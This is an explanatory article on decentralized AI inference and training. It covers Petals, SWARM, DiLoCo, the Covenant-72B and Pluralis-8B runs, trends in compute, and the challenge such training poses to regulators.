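A server can also return false results, either to manipulate a user's output or to avoid doing the work. Borzunov and colleagues first proposed that servers deposit points as a pledge and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each input and output. Anyone who proved an error to a trusted third party could claim the pledge. In the second paper, they proposed validators that send test requests disguised as ordinary ones and ban servers that answer incorrectly. A user could also send the same data through two separate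 chains and compare the results, using twice as much of the swarm's computing power. These measures would make cheating riskier but would not rule it out.

Finally, people can use Petals without contributing a GPU. The proposed remedy was to reward servers with points that their owners could spend on faster service. The project instead introduced a more modest reward, letting anyone who hosted at least ten blocks display a name or link on the swarm's monitoring page. It also gave clients options to use only certain servers or to block others.

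### What became of the public swarm

In January 2023, the programmer Simon Willison tried the public swarm from a free online notebook and found that it ran BLOOM "exactly as advertised" after an 8-gigabyte download. Later that year, the swarm ran the largest versions of Llama and Llama 2 at up to 5 or 6 tokens per second, and the project's chatbot ran Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, at about 2. The last numbered release, version 2.2.0, came out on September 6, 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals*.

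Work on the code continued for another year. The project added Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters to its instructions. Larger models need more volunteers at the same time, because a swarm that lacks even one block cannot generate anything. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 200 gigabytes, so it needs at least nine 24-gigabyte gaming cards, not counting memory for a cache.

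The last change to the code dates from September 7, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. In the year to about November 2025, it recorded ten new problem reports and six proposed changes, and the maintainers accepted none of the changes. More than 600 people still bookmarked the project during that year. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *petals by bigscience-workshop* rated it inactive, and in November 2026 the official download page for Petals still offered version 2.2.0 with a minor patch. Volunteers can keep running the old code, but these records do not show how many still do.

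## Do these methods decentralize AI capability?

Decentralizing AI can mean letting more people use existing large models, letting more people create new ones, or reducing a few companies' control over the most capable models. The developers of SWARM and Petals argued mainly for the first two, because the shortage of large clusters holds back research, such as work on less common languages.

Dettmers described the GPU shortage at universities in a 2024 Interconnects interview, *Interviewing Tim Dettmers on open-source AI*. The University of Washington had about 600 GPUs, and he could usually get 100 or 200 of them through a queue for idle machines. When he applied for jobs elsewhere, he found that very few institutions had good GPU systems. Some academics bought GPUs but found that their storage or network was too slow to use them fully.

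### Using existing models

Volunteers can host a model on Petals only if its developer has published the weights (the trained parameters). In the interview, Dettmers expected developers to stop releasing such models. He had heard that Meta would probably not release Llama 4, the next version of its open model, and predicted, "We will not get GPT-5 level open source models."

He was wrong. Meta published Llama 4's weights in April 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. By the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were only months behind the strongest closed ones and therefore well ahead of GPT-5. In December 2025, Dettmers preferred Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding. Another of his opinions from the interview has held up better. He thought open models might overtake closed ones in practice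 because people can fine-tune them, build them into larger systems and know that nobody will change them without notice.

People who download a model's published weights still need a way to run it. Large models are cheap to run only on many GPUs with many users to keep them busy, and Dettmers blames this for open models' limited impact so far. He thinks better software could let small operators run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI runs its own models.

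Dettmers's coding agents avoid the problem by using a smaller model. A large open model generates thousands of worked examples from a private codebase, and a 32-billion-parameter model trains on them to adapt to that code. Generating 7,000 examples takes 19 GPU-days. The small model then does as well on that code as its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, though he says it falls short of the best models in general. This approach doesn't require a swarm, but it needs a good open model as the teacher.

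Borzunov and colleagues did not expect Petals to create new dangers, since the models it runs are already public. Unlike a commercial service, a swarm has no operator who can refuse requests and ban users. Petals still probably adds little risk, because someone planning to misuse an open model could rent a few GPUs and run it privately, and faster.

### Two ways to train over the internet

The main alternative to SWARM is DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site holds the whole model and trains it independently for many steps before communicating with the others. All sites start a round with the same parameters θ. After its own steps, site r has parameters θᵣ and calculates the difference θ − θᵣ. The sites average these differences, and each uses the average to update θ, so they all begin the next round with the same model.

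According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), with 500 steps per round, the sites exchange data 500 times less often than in ordinary data parallelism, with a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to get the same result.

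DiLoCo reduces communication but not memory use, so every participant needs enough hardware for the entire model, unlike in SWARM. Groups have used both approaches in large runs.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Based on | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | DiLoCo | 6 × 10²² |
| Node0-7.5B, 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | SWARM | 2 × 10²¹ |
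| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 8 B200s per participant | DiLoCo | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, plus the company's own | SWARM | 3 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | SWARM | 7 × 10²⁰ |

The last column shows the total arithmetic done in training. The operators of Pluralis-8B measured their figure, and the others are estimates based on the usual six operations per parameter per token. H100s, B200s and A100s are all data-center GPUs, so only the two runs with the smallest models relied on consumer hardware.

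### The DiLoCo runs

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 for about 38 minutes at a time, with 7 minutes of synchronizing after each stretch. For INTELLECT-2, the company used more than 800 machines to generate practice answers for improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model. This method suits slow connections because the machines writing the answers can use a version of the model a few steps out of date. But Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect trained the next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

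*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run in the table. Participants trained for 30 steps per round and then sent only the 64 largest differences in each block of 4,096. Each difference sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each machine saved what it had left out and added it to the next round.

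Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. A program called a validator guarded against sabotage and freeloading by testing whether a participant's update reduced the model's errors on a small sample of text. It also checked whether the update helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, to catch anyone who had copied another's work. A blockchain coordinated the process, and participants earned rewards for useful updates.

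The finished Covenant-72B model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 84.3%. Covenant-72B's results are strong for a model trained over the internet, but Llama 2 came out in July 2023, more than two and a half years earlier.

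Few people could take part. A server with eight B200s rents for about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month, and Cruz objects in *Orion-100B* that under such conditions "almost no one can join". Participation was also lower than planned, and Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule.

### The SWARM runs

The company Pluralis Research has done the most to develop SWARM's approach. Its Node0-7.5B training run built on SWARM's design and on hivemind, and Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the company could not have built its software without hivemind. The run exposed a flaw in SWARM's routing. SWARM put new peers at the front of the queue to measure their speed, so slow machines that kept joining and leaving took work from faster ones. Pluralis moved new peers to the back of the queue.

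Pluralis's next run, Pluralis-8B, lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains how the run solved much of SWARM's traffic problem. The activations for one sequence of 4,096 tokens come to 671 megabits, which take over three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis built the model so that the information passed between layers always fits into a much shorter list of numbers, from which the next machine can reconstruct the activations, and this reduces the traffic about a hundredfold.

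Pluralis also stopped averaging all gradients after every batch, as SWARM does. Machines with the same layers update their own copies separately, and every 20 steps they average a small random selection of their parameters in the background. To keep the progress a machine makes during the averaging, the software adds only the difference between the average and the machine's earlier values to its current values. This combines SWARM's division of the model with DiLoCo's separate training between synchronizations.

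The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of computing power, that was 63% of the throughput of a cluster of H100s. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the model's final error was close to that of a centralized run.

Even so, Avraham and colleagues concede that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Only the company's machines held the first and last stages or calculated the averages. Each of the five middle stages also had four company machines. A company server controlled who could join and assigned their layers. Training would have stopped if Pluralis had withdrawn.

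Early in the run, Pluralis supplied 92% of the computing power and outside contributors supplied 8%, according to the company's public dashboard, though the split may have changed later. Pluralis also set a minimum connection speed of 200 megabits per second, at least twice the typical internet speed.

Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, used a SWARM-inspired method for Orion-100B. It split the model into 16 stages and rented three A100s for each, spread over five data centers in the United States. While training, the GPUs ran about 65% as fast as they would have in one place. The company stopped after two days because of the cost. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, reaching Covenant-72B's token count would have taken almost four years, so the run tested the training system but did not produce a useful model.

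Cruz points out that a participant could join with a single A100 GPU at $1.25 an hour, and that 16 of them, enough for the whole model, would cost $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant participant. This makes it cheaper to join, but it doesn't make computing cheaper. The Covenant participant's eight B200s cost 2.5 times as much as the sixteen A100s but are more than three times as fast, by Nvidia's specifications.

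Donated hardware is another way to make model creation more open. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and would train on 18 trillion tokens. This training requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B required. The Marin project publishes its code, experiments and training logs, so outsiders can follow and contribute to the research. The foundation of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing power, so the project depends on one donor.

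### Control of the most capable models

In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the runs for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The most powerful active network it found, which was training Covenant-72B, was about 300 times slower than a leading data center.

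The gap had been shrinking. Since 2020, the computation used in decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold per year, compared with fivefold for the largest centralized runs. If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. The 2026 runs in the table fall short of that pace. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had some sixteen months earlier. Twentyfold annual growth would have meant about fifty times as much, but two runs are too few to establish a new trend.

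Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* makes the most ambitious argument that the gap will close. It holds that efficiency matters less than the total computing power a network can attract, since people will choose the best model even if it cost more to train. Bitcoin shows how much computing power a network can attract by paying participants. In 2022 its miners used about 17 gigawatts on average, some 70 times as much as the 350,000 GPUs Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use.

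Epoch AI also sees room for decentralized training to grow. The largest data centers hold less than 2% of the world's AI computing power, and much of the rest may sit idle for long periods. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷, enough to train a leading model in 2025.

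But the Bitcoin comparison has become weaker as data centers have grown. Large companies are now building sites of about a gigawatt each and connecting them. Bitcoin miners can also sell the bitcoin they receive immediately, while a half-trained model earns nothing. Pluralis' *A Third Path* proposes paying contributors with part-ownership of the model. Their shares would be worth something only if people couldn't copy the weights, so Pluralis is developing ways to prevent any participant from assembling the full model. More people would own such a model, but nobody could download it and run it independently, which is possible with the models on Petals.

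Companies with large clusters can use the same techniques. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. This would decentralize the hardware but not the control over it. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade, though slow connections alone would not stop them.

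### Dettmers's argument about hardware

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers gives a different reason for capable AI to spread. He expects the leading companies to slow down and others to catch up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be able to do everything humans can, including physical work.

Dettmers argues that each further improvement in AI takes exponentially more computation. For years GPUs improved exponentially too, which kept costs manageable. But he believes their performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from changes manufacturers can make only once, such as moving from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit. He considers these changes nearly exhausted and predicted that scaling would last one or two more years. After that, huge clusters could become a burden to their owners, and smaller companies with good ideas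 could match them, as could anyone with an open model and efficient software.

The essay does not discuss decentralized training, but its argument has mixed implications for such training. If new GPUs stop improving, volunteers' older cards will remain competitive for longer. But Dettmers also argues that moving data takes more and more resources relative to computing, and a swarm moves data over much slower links than a cluster does.

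Two readers of Dettmers's essay, Bruere and Brower (2025), questioned in *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen* whether the limits of GPUs apply to computing in general. Bruere pointed to analog chips that promise to be orders of magnitude more efficient, and Brower pointed to the human brain, which runs on about 40 watts. Neither showed that comparable hardware was close to production.

The slowdown had not arrived by the end of 2026. The strongest models improved quickly throughout the year, although the period Dettmers allowed for further scaling is not over. Even so, open-weight models stayed within months of the leaders. They gave many more people access to capable AI, but the companies that make them have large clusters and can stop publishing weights at any time.

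### The difficulty for regulators

Governments that want to oversee advanced AI can start with the places where companies train it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that this approach is appealing because large data centers are easy to detect and belong to a handful of owners. If a company divides its training among several large sites, a government can still hold it responsible. But when thousands of participants in different countries train a model together, there may be no site to inspect and no single owner to regulate. Pluralis wants its system to keep training, at reduced speed, even if a government cuts off access to rented cloud GPUs.

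The title of Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* sums up the usual reply. The runs so far have been easy to find and small compared with the models that most worry regulators. Covenant-72B's participants needed expensive data-center GPUs and exchanged their updates through storage run by the American company Cloudflare. Pluralis approved each machine in its 2026 run and showed the run's progress on a public website.

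Some of these central points may disappear. Pluralis says it aims to build a system that works without central coordination. In Pluralis-8B, activations still passed through separate coordinating programs between stages. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that peers sent activations directly to each other in a 13-billion-parameter test in September 2026.
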